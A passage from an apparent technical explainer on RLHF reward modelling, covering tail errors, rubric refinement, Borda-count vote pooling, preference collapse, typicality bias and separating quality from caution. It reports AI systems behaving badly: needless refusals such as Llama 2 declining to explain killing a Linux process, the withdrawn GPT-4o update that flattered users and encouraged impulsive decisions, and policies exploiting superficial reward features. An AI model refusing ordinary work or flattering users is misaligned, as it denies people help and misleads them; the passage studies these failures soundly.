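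A reward model can fail on the policy's outputs even when the source of an answer doesn't predict whether it is better. In a medical experiment in *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on pairs of answers from the policy and another on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the source could not predict the winner. The policy trained with the first reward model beat a fixed opponent 26.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the second, so using the stronger model's answers made the result worse. Combining both sets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on a separate medical benchmark did not change. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra examples taught the reward model superficial features that the judge favored.

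One theoretical reason to expect this is that the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy wrote the training answers, even with unlimited data, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. The Bradley-Terry model has to summarise all preferences with one score per answer, and when no set of scores fits every comparison, it fits the most common kinds of answer best. A model that reads both answers and predicts the winner directly avoids this problem in principle, although with limited data it will still be less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

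### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a small number of excellent answers is worth this effort, because a reward model's mistakes on these answers, which they call the high-reward tail, do far more damage than its mistakes elsewhere.

The argument starts from the exact solution given earlier, in which training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β). Suppose that the true quality of the reference model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that an answer with quality 0.9 is better than 90% of them. Suppose also that the reward model gives scores with the same even spread, though perhaps in the wrong order. The theorem then says that the average true quality after training is

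∫ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1

where u is a score and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the answers that get that score. The KL divergence from the reference model depends only on β, so a bad reward model moves the policy just as far as a good one. The factor e^(u/β) decides where mistakes count. At β = 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest scores carries 63% of the weight, and the bottom half carries 0.7%.

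Putting different mistakes into the formula gives the following averages, which are also the policy's win rates against the reference model:

| Reward model's ranking | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Worst half in reverse order | 89.8% | 99.0% |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Best half in reverse order | 59.5% | 51.0% |

Reversing the best half ruins the result, but the worst half can be reversed with almost no effect. Errors near the top also do more harm as β falls, with the loss from reversing the best tenth growing from 1 point to 8. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward model that ranks only the best tenth correctly can still come close to the ideal win rate at moderate KL. A reward model's average accuracy over random pairs is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, because most of those pairs contain no excellent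 answer.

### Refining a rubric with excellent answers

To get accuracy at the top without training on off-policy text directly, Zhang and colleagues used strong answers to write better rubrics. A criterion such as "recommends urgent imaging" applies to any author's answer, so it should carry over to the policy better than a learned score. The method works on one prompt at a time:

1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone.
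2. A judge model scores a pool of answers with the current rubric, and the two highest-scoring answers go forward.
3. GPT-4.1 reads those two answers, looks for what distinguishes them, and adds or revises criteria accordingly.
4. The process repeats with the new rubric.

In one example, two answers about a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye both scored 18 out of 20 at first. The refined rubric added criteria for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for some smaller points, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

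The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on rubrics of different quality. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pool from 16 leading models of 2025. The first three columns show how often the policy beat a version of the same model that its makers had already trained to reason. The last two show how often the rubric matched GPT-4.1's judgment of which of two answers was better.

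| Rubric | General prompts | Medicine | Finance | Agreement on strong answers | Agreement on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
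| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The researchers counted ties as errors, and strong answers often tied, so rubrics with agreement below 50% didn't necessarily do worse than guessing. Some of the improvement may come from fewer ties, which is still useful for training. The better rubrics also delayed over-optimisation. In longer runs on medicine and finance, policies trained on the initial rubric or a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the diverse rubrics declined only late in training.

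The evidence for using great answers is stronger than the evidence for diversity. On general prompts, diversity added one point, which could be chance in a test of 1,000 prompts, and agreement on strong answers fell slightly. Refinement also made a large difference in the medical results. The initial rubric scored 21.7%, below the 26.8% for the reward model trained on the policy's own answers, while the best refined rubric scored 34.4%.

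Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that disagreement between two models wouldn't obscure the effect of the examples. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences, not people's. Scores also rose on two professional benchmarks with criteria from experts, from 0.300 to 0.351 in medicine and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance, which makes it less likely that the policy only learned to match GPT-4.1's preferences. Several of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in showing that better examples improve results.

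The general prompts also left out creative writing and other open-ended requests, because the researchers wanted prompts with an objectively better answer. Their example of a prompt without one was a request for a bedtime story. The method may still suit questions such as why a reform failed, because comparing two excellent explanations can reveal a specific point that only one of them makes. A rubric built from that comparison rewards the policy for making the point. It doesn't reward insights missing from all the strong answers, which are the ones developers would most like to see.

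### When the reference model almost never shows the quality

The theorem assumes that quality is spread evenly across answers, which is a poor description of a rare quality such as insight. Under that assumption, an insightful answer in the top hundredth scores only about 0.01 higher than the answers just below it. At β = 0.1, even a perfect reward model would then raise the share of insightful answers from 1% to only 9.5%. In the earlier example, where an insight was worth a full point, the same β raised the share to 99.6%. The difference comes entirely from how many points an insight is worth. Developers who convert scores to percentiles, or who judge success by win rate alone, will therefore give rare qualities very little weight. The policy in the table still won about 90% of the time even with the best tenth of answers ranked in reverse order.

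The theorem also assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, which isn't true of real reward models. Suppose 1% of answers are insightful and another 1% are fluent nonsense that the reward model scores just as highly. Training will multiply the frequency of both by the same factor, so half of the apparent insights will be false however small β is. This strengthens the conclusion that the top of the scale matters most, but it also means the training set should include convincing failures alongside the insights.

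Finally, training can only reinforce insights that appear in the policy's samples. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt. If 1 answer in 10,000 contains an insight, only about 1 group of 16 in 625 includes one, so even a perfect reward model would have almost nothing to reward.

In that case it makes more sense to train the policy to imitate the borrowed examples first. When Zhang and colleagues did this with two Gemini 2.5 Pro answers for each general prompt, the win rate rose from 5.2% to 35.9%, which was most of what the best rubrics achieved. This result doesn't show whether imitation transfers insight as well as general quality, but developers can check by screening a few thousand of the new model's answers. If insights appear often enough in ordinary samples, that model can serve as the reference model, and raters can compare its own answers instead of borrowed ones.

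## Combining ratings that disagree, and why the result tends to be conventional

Once raters have compared the answers, the reward model turns their choices into one score per answer. This loses information even when every rater judges carefully, because the score reflects the balance of votes but not how strongly raters felt or who voted which way.

Suppose raters compare a bold answer about the failed reform with a bland one, and 40% prefer the bold answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the bland answer's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the reference model writes both equally often and β is 0.1, training divides the bold answer's odds by about 58, so the policy writes it only 1.7% of the time, even though 40% of raters prefer it.

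The comparisons also don't record how strongly each rater prefers an answer. Suppose everyone would rate the bland answer 6 out of 10, while the 40% would rate the bold answer 10 and the other 60% would rate it 5. The bold answer has the higher average rating, 7 against 6, but the policy still almost never writes it.

### Pooled comparisons work like an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when something that affects raters' choices, such as who the rater is, never reaches the reward model. They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

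BC(a) = (1/N) · Σ p(a, b), summed over all N answers b

where p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate has to equal its observed one, and the predicted rate rises with the score. An answer that wins more often on average therefore gets a higher score. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes, this assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, so real reward models only approximate it.

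An answer's Borda count is equivalent to its average percentile across the raters' individual rankings. A rater who thinks an answer is slightly better than the rest therefore contributes as much as one who thinks it is far better. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income US students. If including the information gives the 20% who need it a benefit of 10 points and reduces the benefit to everyone else by 1 point, it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points but loses the vote by 80 to 20.

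The Borda count can even overrule a majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding an option similar to an existing one can change the winner. For example, suppose 55% of raters prefer the bold answer to the bland one. The developers then add a slightly worse copy of the bland answer, which everyone ranks just below the original:

| Answer | Wins against bold | Wins against bland | Wins against the copy | Average |
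|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Bland | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Copy of bland | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The bland answer now has the highest average because it always beats its copy. The best-fitting scores imply that it would beat the bold answer 63% of the time, although only 45% of raters prefer the bland answer. With equal starting probabilities and a β of 0.1, adding the copy would reduce how often the policy writes the bold answer from 88% to 0.5%.

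A policy's samples contain many versions of the usual answer and few of anything else, so the best version of the usual answer can easily win many comparisons against the other versions. This puts unusual answers at a serious disadvantage. Developers can reduce the effect with little effort by removing near-duplicates before they choose pairs to compare.

Developers can also choose a different voting rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different training losses implement different rules, and argues that developers should choose one deliberately. A strict majority rule, for instance, would ignore the copy but still reject the bold answer in the first example, which only 40% prefer. Any rule that picks a single winner will leave one of the two groups without the answer it prefers.

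### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) looks at the next step, in which training turns the scores into a policy. The policy usually fails to reproduce the raters' preferences, even if the reward model reproduces them exactly. Without a KL penalty, a 51% majority for one answer is enough to make the policy write it every time. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for extreme cases in which the policy virtually disregards a minority's preference.

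With the penalty, the result depends on β and on how often the reference model wrote each answer. The table shows how often the policy would write the bold answer that 40% of raters prefer, assuming that it writes only these two:

| β | Reference model writes both equally often | Reference model writes the bold answer 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 1.4% |
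| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The policy matches the raters' 40% only when β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability. The second condition rarely holds. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small models, the reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect length is part of the reason, since each added word lowers a text's probability.

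Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. The policy maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y), and the best solution is π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), which gives the bold answer its 40%. This solution would also give some probability to gibberish if applied to every possible text, so the practical version keeps the usual penalty for texts to which the reference model assigns very low probability. This version reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model (where zero is perfect agreement) from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a 1.3-billion-parameter one. However, in one setting the outputs were also nearly twice as long, and the measure compares the policy with the reward model, not with people.

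Matching the share of raters who prefer each answer makes sense only if both preferences are legitimate. If 40% of raters pick a false answer because it sounds convincing, a policy that matches them will write the false answer 40% of the time.

### Typicality bias

In the examples above, the bold answer loses because raters have different tastes. It can also lose when raters agree, if they all lean towards what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that this typicality bias is a major cause of mode collapse. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they tend to judge easily processed statements as truer. Leaving out a term that is the same for every answer, the paper models the reward as

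r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and α is the weight raters give to typicality.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating and checked whether the more predictable answer was rated more helpful. They measured predictability with two base models, which are trained only to predict text. The fitted α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Using the Llama estimate, an answer that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

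This is good evidence that raters prefer predictable answers, but weaker evidence that they are biased. The pairs were matched on correctness, not on clarity or completeness, so raters may prefer the predictable answers partly because they are clearer or more complete. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often faulty, though being hard to predict isn't a fault in itself.

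*Verbalized Sampling* also found that, in four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more predictable one about 52–62% of the time. But the researchers didn't match the paired answers on correctness, and only two of the four datasets relied entirely on human ratings. Judge models may have the same problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that they favour text they find easy to predict, though it found that post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text, barely increases this preference.

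Putting the biased reward into the exact solution for the best policy gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y))/β)

Since exp((α/β) · log π_ref(y)) is just π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, this simplifies to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates the reference model's existing tendencies. Suppose the reference model produces three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α equals β, γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their total gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The rarest joke becomes much rarer although nobody thinks it is worse. Unlike the loss of minority taste, this would happen even with a single rater.

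The fitted 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers fitted α to the average per token (a word or part of a word). For answers that are all 200 tokens long, the equivalent α is 0.57/200. At a β of 0.1, that gives a γ of only about 1.03, whereas using 0.57 would give 6.7.

Even so, the effect could be large, because the probabilities of long answers differ enormously. One standard deviation in predictability adds about 0.35 points of reward. At a β of 0.1, this multiplies the more predictable answer's probability relative to its rival by about 33, if the reward model fully learns the bias.

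Developers could subtract an estimate of the typicality bonus from each score, or compare answers that are about equally predictable. Subtracting too much would penalise clear writing and reward odd phrasing. The paper's remedy is to prompt the finished model differently, which leaves the reward unchanged.

### Other causes of narrow output

Human preferences don't explain every loss of variety. In 2022, the researcher Janus described in *Mysteries of mode collapse* how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer each time someone asked it "are bugs real?". Janus originally attributed this to RLHF, but later added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a different method, so raters may still have influenced the result.

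Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, can narrow its output by itself. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Models can also be too varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared the similarity among each of four small models' answers with the similarity among people's answers. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. On surveys, three of the models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Training on more human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. Better ratings may therefore do little for a model that lost its variety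 earlier, so developers should measure the reference model's variety before blaming the raters.

### Which disagreements to keep

Averaging is the right choice when disagreement is noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the noise has the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution isn't too unusual, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average value to raters. They also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, so developers who want to preserve how strongly raters feel or what a minority prefers have to collect more information.

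Raters often disagree for identifiable reasons, not at random. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. After setting aside cases with only slight preferences, they found that raters favoured different answers in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then sorted a sample of the divided pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the sampled pairs from the first dataset and 44% from the second. The corresponding figures were 20% and 22% for unclear prompts, 14% and 22% for aesthetic taste, and 14% and 24% for errors in the answers.

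Standard reward models largely failed to detect these divisions. One model trained on combined ratings from the second dataset scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on which was better. The difference was 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite answers and 0.86 when most raters considered the answers equal. A policy trained on those scores would learn to favor one side of a dispute nearly as strongly as an answer that raters agreed was better.

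What developers should do depends on the cause:

| Why raters disagree | What to do |
|---|---|
| They are unsure and would choose differently another day | Average their choices |
| Some of them missed an error | Check the facts before using the label |
| The prompt has several reasonable readings | Clarify the prompt and ask again |
| They like different lengths or formats | Compare answers of similar length and format |
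| They have different tastes or expertise | Keep the disagreement |

The repeated comparisons that developers use to screen raters also help to distinguish random choices from firm preferences. If every rater picks the bold answer at random 40% of the time, those who picked it once will pick it again only 40% of the time. If 40% of raters firmly prefer it, nearly all of them will pick it again. Developers can also check whether the same people favour bold answers to other questions.

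The last row of the table matters most for insight, because averaging economists' and historians' choices would hide that an explanation is valuable to one group. But developers shouldn't preserve disagreements between specialists and raters who can't follow the argument.

### Keeping the whole range of ratings

One way to keep a disagreement is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions. One gives each answer a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

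P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The other assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. Both can reveal when a dataset mixes different standards. The researchers used one set of comparisons that rewarded helpfulness and another that rewarded harmlessness. In the bell-curve version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the first set and 77% on the second, but only 53% on the two combined.

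A bell curve has only one peak, so it poorly describes ratings that split into two groups. In the opening example, the bold answer's ratings have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.4, but nobody gave it a 7. If everyone gives the bland answer a 6, the formula gives the bold answer a 66% chance of winning, but the bold answer actually wins 40% of the time.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids assuming a fixed shape for the distribution of scores. Its method refines random noise step by step into a possible score, and repeating this many times produces a range of scores that can have several peaks. When Wang and colleagues compared these predicted scores with repeated human ratings, the predictions had more distinct peaks where people disagreed more. The method has to draw many scores for each answer, although the part that does so is small. It also can't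 recover intensity from ordinary comparisons. To train on pairs alone, Wang and colleagues had to invent target scores, with the same gap between winner and loser in every pair.

Predicting the range of ratings only helps if developers use it in training instead of reducing it to the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the bottom of the range to make their reward model reject answers that some raters might consider harmful. To encourage bold answers, developers could use the top instead. In the opening example, the 80th percentile is 10 for the bold answer and 6 for the bland one, while the 10th percentile is 5 for the bold answer and 6 for the bland one. However, an answer can also score well at the 80th percentile because a quarter of the raters mistook nonsense for a good answer.

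The main drawback is that each answer needs several ratings. With a fixed budget, collecting five ratings per answer means rating a fifth as many answers. Predicting all of an answer's ratings usually works better than predicting only their variance. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that models trained to predict the variance directly can overfit noise, although this approach did slightly better on one measure for offensive language. The worst method treated ratings as unrelated categories, so confusing a 4 with a 5 counted as much as confusing a 1 with a 5.

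### Recording the strength of a preference

A cheaper option is to ask raters whether the winner is slightly or much better. Earlier methods assigned fixed numbers to these labels. For example, Llama 2's developers tried adding 3 points to the required score gap for "significantly better" and 1 point for "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that such numbers are arbitrary and need retuning whenever the scale changes. Its method learns both the scores and the cut-offs between labels from the data. It predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test is fairly lenient.

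Accounting for how strongly raters prefer an answer can reverse the result. Suppose the 40% who prefer the bold answer call it much better, and the other 60% call it slightly worse. With cut-offs at a score gap of 0.5 for "slightly" and 1.5 for "much", the best fit puts the bold answer 0.22 points ahead. With equal starting probabilities and a β of 0.1, the policy would then write the bold answer about 90% of the time, up from 1.7% when strength is ignored, even though most raters prefer the other answer. Other cut-offs would give different figures.

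This method takes raters little extra time, but it gives more influence to those who use strong words. Developers should check how often each rater says "much better" and adjust for habitual exaggeration. Raters who know how the system works could also exaggerate on purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that ordinary pooled comparisons already give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

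### Separate reward models for groups or people

If developers have recorded who gave each rating, and have enough ratings from each group, they can train a separate reward model for each group. The policy could then learn to write for either economists or historians.

Training a separate model for each person requires much more data per person. Marco and colleagues trained models for individual readers, many of whom had rated only a few texts, so the researchers turned each reader's ratings into pairs. Ten rated texts produce up to 45 pairs, but those pairs contain no more information than the ten ratings.

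Sharing information between raters reduces the problem. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to model disagreement, describes systems that represent each rater as a short list of learned numbers and can handle thousands of people with few ratings each. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a related method. It learns a small set of basic reward functions from everyone, then gives person i the score

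r_i(y) = w_i1 · v_1(y) + … + w_iK · v_K(y)

where v_1 to v_K are the shared functions and the weights w belong to that person. A newcomer needs only K weights, which the method can fit from very few comparisons. But the shared functions can only capture differences that were visible among the original raters. If hardly any of them valued a certain kind of insight, no set of weights is likely to recover it.

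With separate models, developers must also decide whose score to use when the policy has no information about its reader. Averaging the scores would bring back the original problem. Developers could instead train on each group's reward in turn and name the intended audience in the prompt.

### Letting users supply the criteria

A customisable reward model takes a user's criteria as input along with the answers, so one model can serve people who want opposite things. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied 10,794 comparisons of answers to creative and everyday requests. Two annotators who reviewed 50 of them considered both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases. Seven standard reward models predicted the users' choices only about 60–69% of the time on average.

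Jia and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to suggest reasons why someone might prefer each answer. The same kinds of reason, such as wanting detail or wanting brevity, appeared for both winning and losing answers. A small reward model that received these criteria picked the matching answer 97.27% of the time, compared with 91.96% for GPT-4.1. These figures are weak evidence of how well the reward model would serve real users, because GPT-4o wrote each criterion after seeing both answers, with the aim of favouring one of them. The test mainly measured whether the reward model could tell which answer the criterion was written to favour.

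This approach needs no ratings from the individual user, but the user has to say what they want. That works when they want a particular length or tone, or want the model to challenge the standard explanation. It works less well for qualities they can recognize but can't easily describe, where comparing a few pairs of responses would probably be more useful than listing criteria.

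## Separating quality from caution and controversy

Pooling votes and a preference for familiar answers can make a model conventional even when nobody wants it to be cautious. Developers also deliberately train for caution, so that a model won't help with a crime or present a guess as a diagnosis. If raters or reward models score that caution as quality, an unusual but harmless answer can lose points for seeming risky.

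### Four behaviours that people call bland

People who complain that a model is bland may mean any of four things, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose a user asks why a popular school reform failed, and the best explanation is that its most popular feature caused the failure.

| Behaviour | What the policy does with the question | When developers want this | What raters tend to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
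| Refusing | Declines to discuss the reform | When an answer would help someone do serious harm | Refusals when they judge safety, answers when they judge helpfulness |
| Hedging | Explains the failure but says how uncertain the explanation is | When the evidence is weak | Confident answers |
| Staying neutral | Sets out what supporters and opponents believe | When the dispute is about values | Answers that agree with them |
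| Saying nothing distinctive | Lists causes that would fit any failed reform | Never | Familiar answers |

An answer can sound confident without saying anything substantial. It can also be bold while hedging, for example by saying that a popular feature probably caused a failure and adding that the evidence comes from only two regions.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Its October 2025 version, since replaced, gave examples of too much and too little caution (OpenAI, 2025). It counted a refusal to give average test scores by ethnic group as a violation, because the question was factual. For a user who gets dizzy on standing up, a flat diagnosis was also a violation, while the approved answer named the likely cause, mentioned that there were others, and explained when to see a doctor. For a user who asked whether to buy a particular share,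 it was a violation to reply only that the model wasn't a licensed adviser and that the right choice depended on the user's circumstances. The approved answer also declined to give direct advice, but it pointed out that index funds suit most people better. A rater who treated caution as simply good or simply bad would get some of these cases wrong.

### Adding quality and caution into one score

Suppose developers give each answer a quality score and subtract a penalty for risk:

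r = q − λ · c

where q is quality, c is how risky the answer seems, and λ is the price of each unit of risk. A bold answer about the reform scores 2.0 for quality and 1.5 for risk, and a bland one scores 1.2 and 0. If λ is 1, the bland answer wins by 1.2 to 0.5. With equal starting probabilities and a β of 0.1, the policy would then write the bold answer less than once in 1,000 times. The bold answer wins only if λ is below about 0.53.

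The developers could instead charge only for risk beyond a stated limit, L:

r = q − λ · max(0, c − L)

With a limit of 1.5, the bold answer incurs no penalty and wins by 2.0 to 1.2. If λ is still 1, it wins with any limit above 0.7.

However, both formulas let high quality offset harm. An expert answer to a dangerous request might score 5 for quality and 3 for risk. The first formula gives it 2, which beats the bland answer, and the second, with a limit of 1.5, gives it 3.5. For serious harms, exceeding the limit therefore has to disqualify an answer regardless of its quality, while risk below the limit should not lower the score.

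This requires a risk score with a fixed meaning. Comparisons alone can't provide one, so raters also need to say whether each answer crosses the limit. The developers have to define risk as harm. If they ask raters how many people would object to an answer, the explanation that blames the popular feature will get a high risk score even though it endangers nobody.

### Four ways to design the reward

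The simplest design is to train one reward model on both kinds of judgement. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained one on comparisons they had collected for helpfulness and for harmlessness. They found that the two goals conflicted, and that a policy could become evasive if trained too heavily on harmlessness.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined what a reward model learns from that dataset of 160,800 pairs. It compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained with the pairs and one without. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the score with the others held constant. The effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 without the pairs to 2.09 with them, while the effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a text that scores 2.09 higher than another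 has an 89% chance of being preferred.

The trained version also gave extra points for refusing, on top of those for being harmless. That is useful when a request is dangerous. But if the same preference carries over to an awkward question about a school reform, the policy model earns points for declining to answer.

Training raised the reward model's agreement with the human choices from 57% to 74%, but it still disagreed on 26% of pairs. Some of the human choices may have been mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched it both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed both times. The raters may also have been applying a standard that the reward model hadn't learned. Revel and colleagues found that rewriting texts in a more positive tone also made the reward model more likely to disagree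 with the human choice. The model had only 435 million parameters, so these figures illustrate how mixed ratings can go wrong but don't measure current systems.

In 2023, Llama 2's developers used a second design, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used the safety score when a prompt was risky or an answer fell below a safety threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This comes close to penalizing risk only when it passes a limit. A bold answer to an ordinary question about a reform would be scored on helpfulness alone if it met the safety threshold.

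Yet Llama 2 also produced the best-known example of needless refusal. Lambert shows that when a user asked the chat version how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a running program, it refused to explain how to harm processes "or any other living being". Separate scores don't prevent such refusals if the model learns in training to mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones. They do make the fault easier to trace, because developers can check whether an answer scored poorly on safety or on quality.

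In a third design, developers write down what counts as a violation, have a program or judge model check for it, and use raters only for quality. Prohibited acts are usually easier to put into words than insight is, so the articulability gap matters less here. The wording still matters a great deal, because a rule against "controversial claims" would penalise the bold explanation almost as surely as a mixed rating would.

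OpenAI's "safe completions" training, introduced in 2025, rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, so the policy doesn't have to choose between full compliance and refusal. Suppose an answer would be worth 2.0 with one dangerous detail and 1.6 without it. If violations and refusals both earn zero, the answer without the detail earns the highest reward. An answer about the reform could similarly drop an unsupported accusation against a named official and keep the rest of its argument. However, the policy may learn to drop anything close to the limit, including the answer's insight. Quality raters should therefore give credit only for what the answer actually says.

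For insight, the second and third designs work well together. A written rule removes answers that cross the limit, and raters compare the rest without considering risk. If the same people have to do both jobs, they should answer two separate questions, so that a rater who dislikes a conclusion can record the objection outside the quality score.

### When approval works against caution

Raters can also push a policy away from caution. Hosking and colleagues reported in 2023 that people noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in less assertive ones. Leng and colleagues found in 2024 that reward models tended to favour answers that stated high confidence, regardless of quality. Training on such scores can teach a policy to stop hedging even when the evidence is weak.

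The best-documented case comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

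A small calculation shows how this can happen without any fault in the main signal. Suppose the main signal prefers an honest correction to a flattering reply by 0.5 points, while user approval prefers the flattering reply by 1 point:

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user approval | Honest reply's lead | How often the policy writes the honest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 99% |
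| 80% | 20% | 0.2 | 88% |
| 60% | 40% | −0.1 | 27% |

The last column assumes equal starting probabilities and a β of 0.1. The seemingly small change from the second row to the third reverses the result. Lambert's intuition is that the approval signal won because reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective is easiest to move.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. It now plans to block a release over behavioural problems even if the measurements look good.

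OpenAI gives only a tentative explanation of the cause and reports no experiment that removed just the thumbs data. The evidence that user approval did not reveal the problem is stronger, because users liked the model while a few experienced testers had noticed something was wrong.

*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. Using only thumbs-down ratings may also be risky. They usually mean that something went wrong, but users may also reject an accurate answer because they dislike it. A supporter of the school reform who learns that its most popular feature ruined it might well give the answer a thumbs-down, and a reward model can't distinguish that rating from one given for a bad argument.

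### Whether ratings or developers' choices make models bland

Critics often blame RLHF for making models bland, and in 2023 many of them took refusals like the one about the Linux process as a sign of too much RLHF. Lambert argues instead that these refusals mostly reflected an overly cautious period, when safety was one of the things developers could reliably steer with RLHF. The complaint faded quickly, and developers can now measure needless refusals with benchmarks such as XSTest.

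The GPT-4o update supports Lambert on this point. A model trained with human feedback became too agreeable and encouraging, so the method doesn't inherently push models towards caution. Llama 4 is another example. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of the model in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from different models. It reached second place with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released version had a more ordinary tone and later ranked far lower. Voters had rewarded a distinctive style, though not necessarily better ideas.

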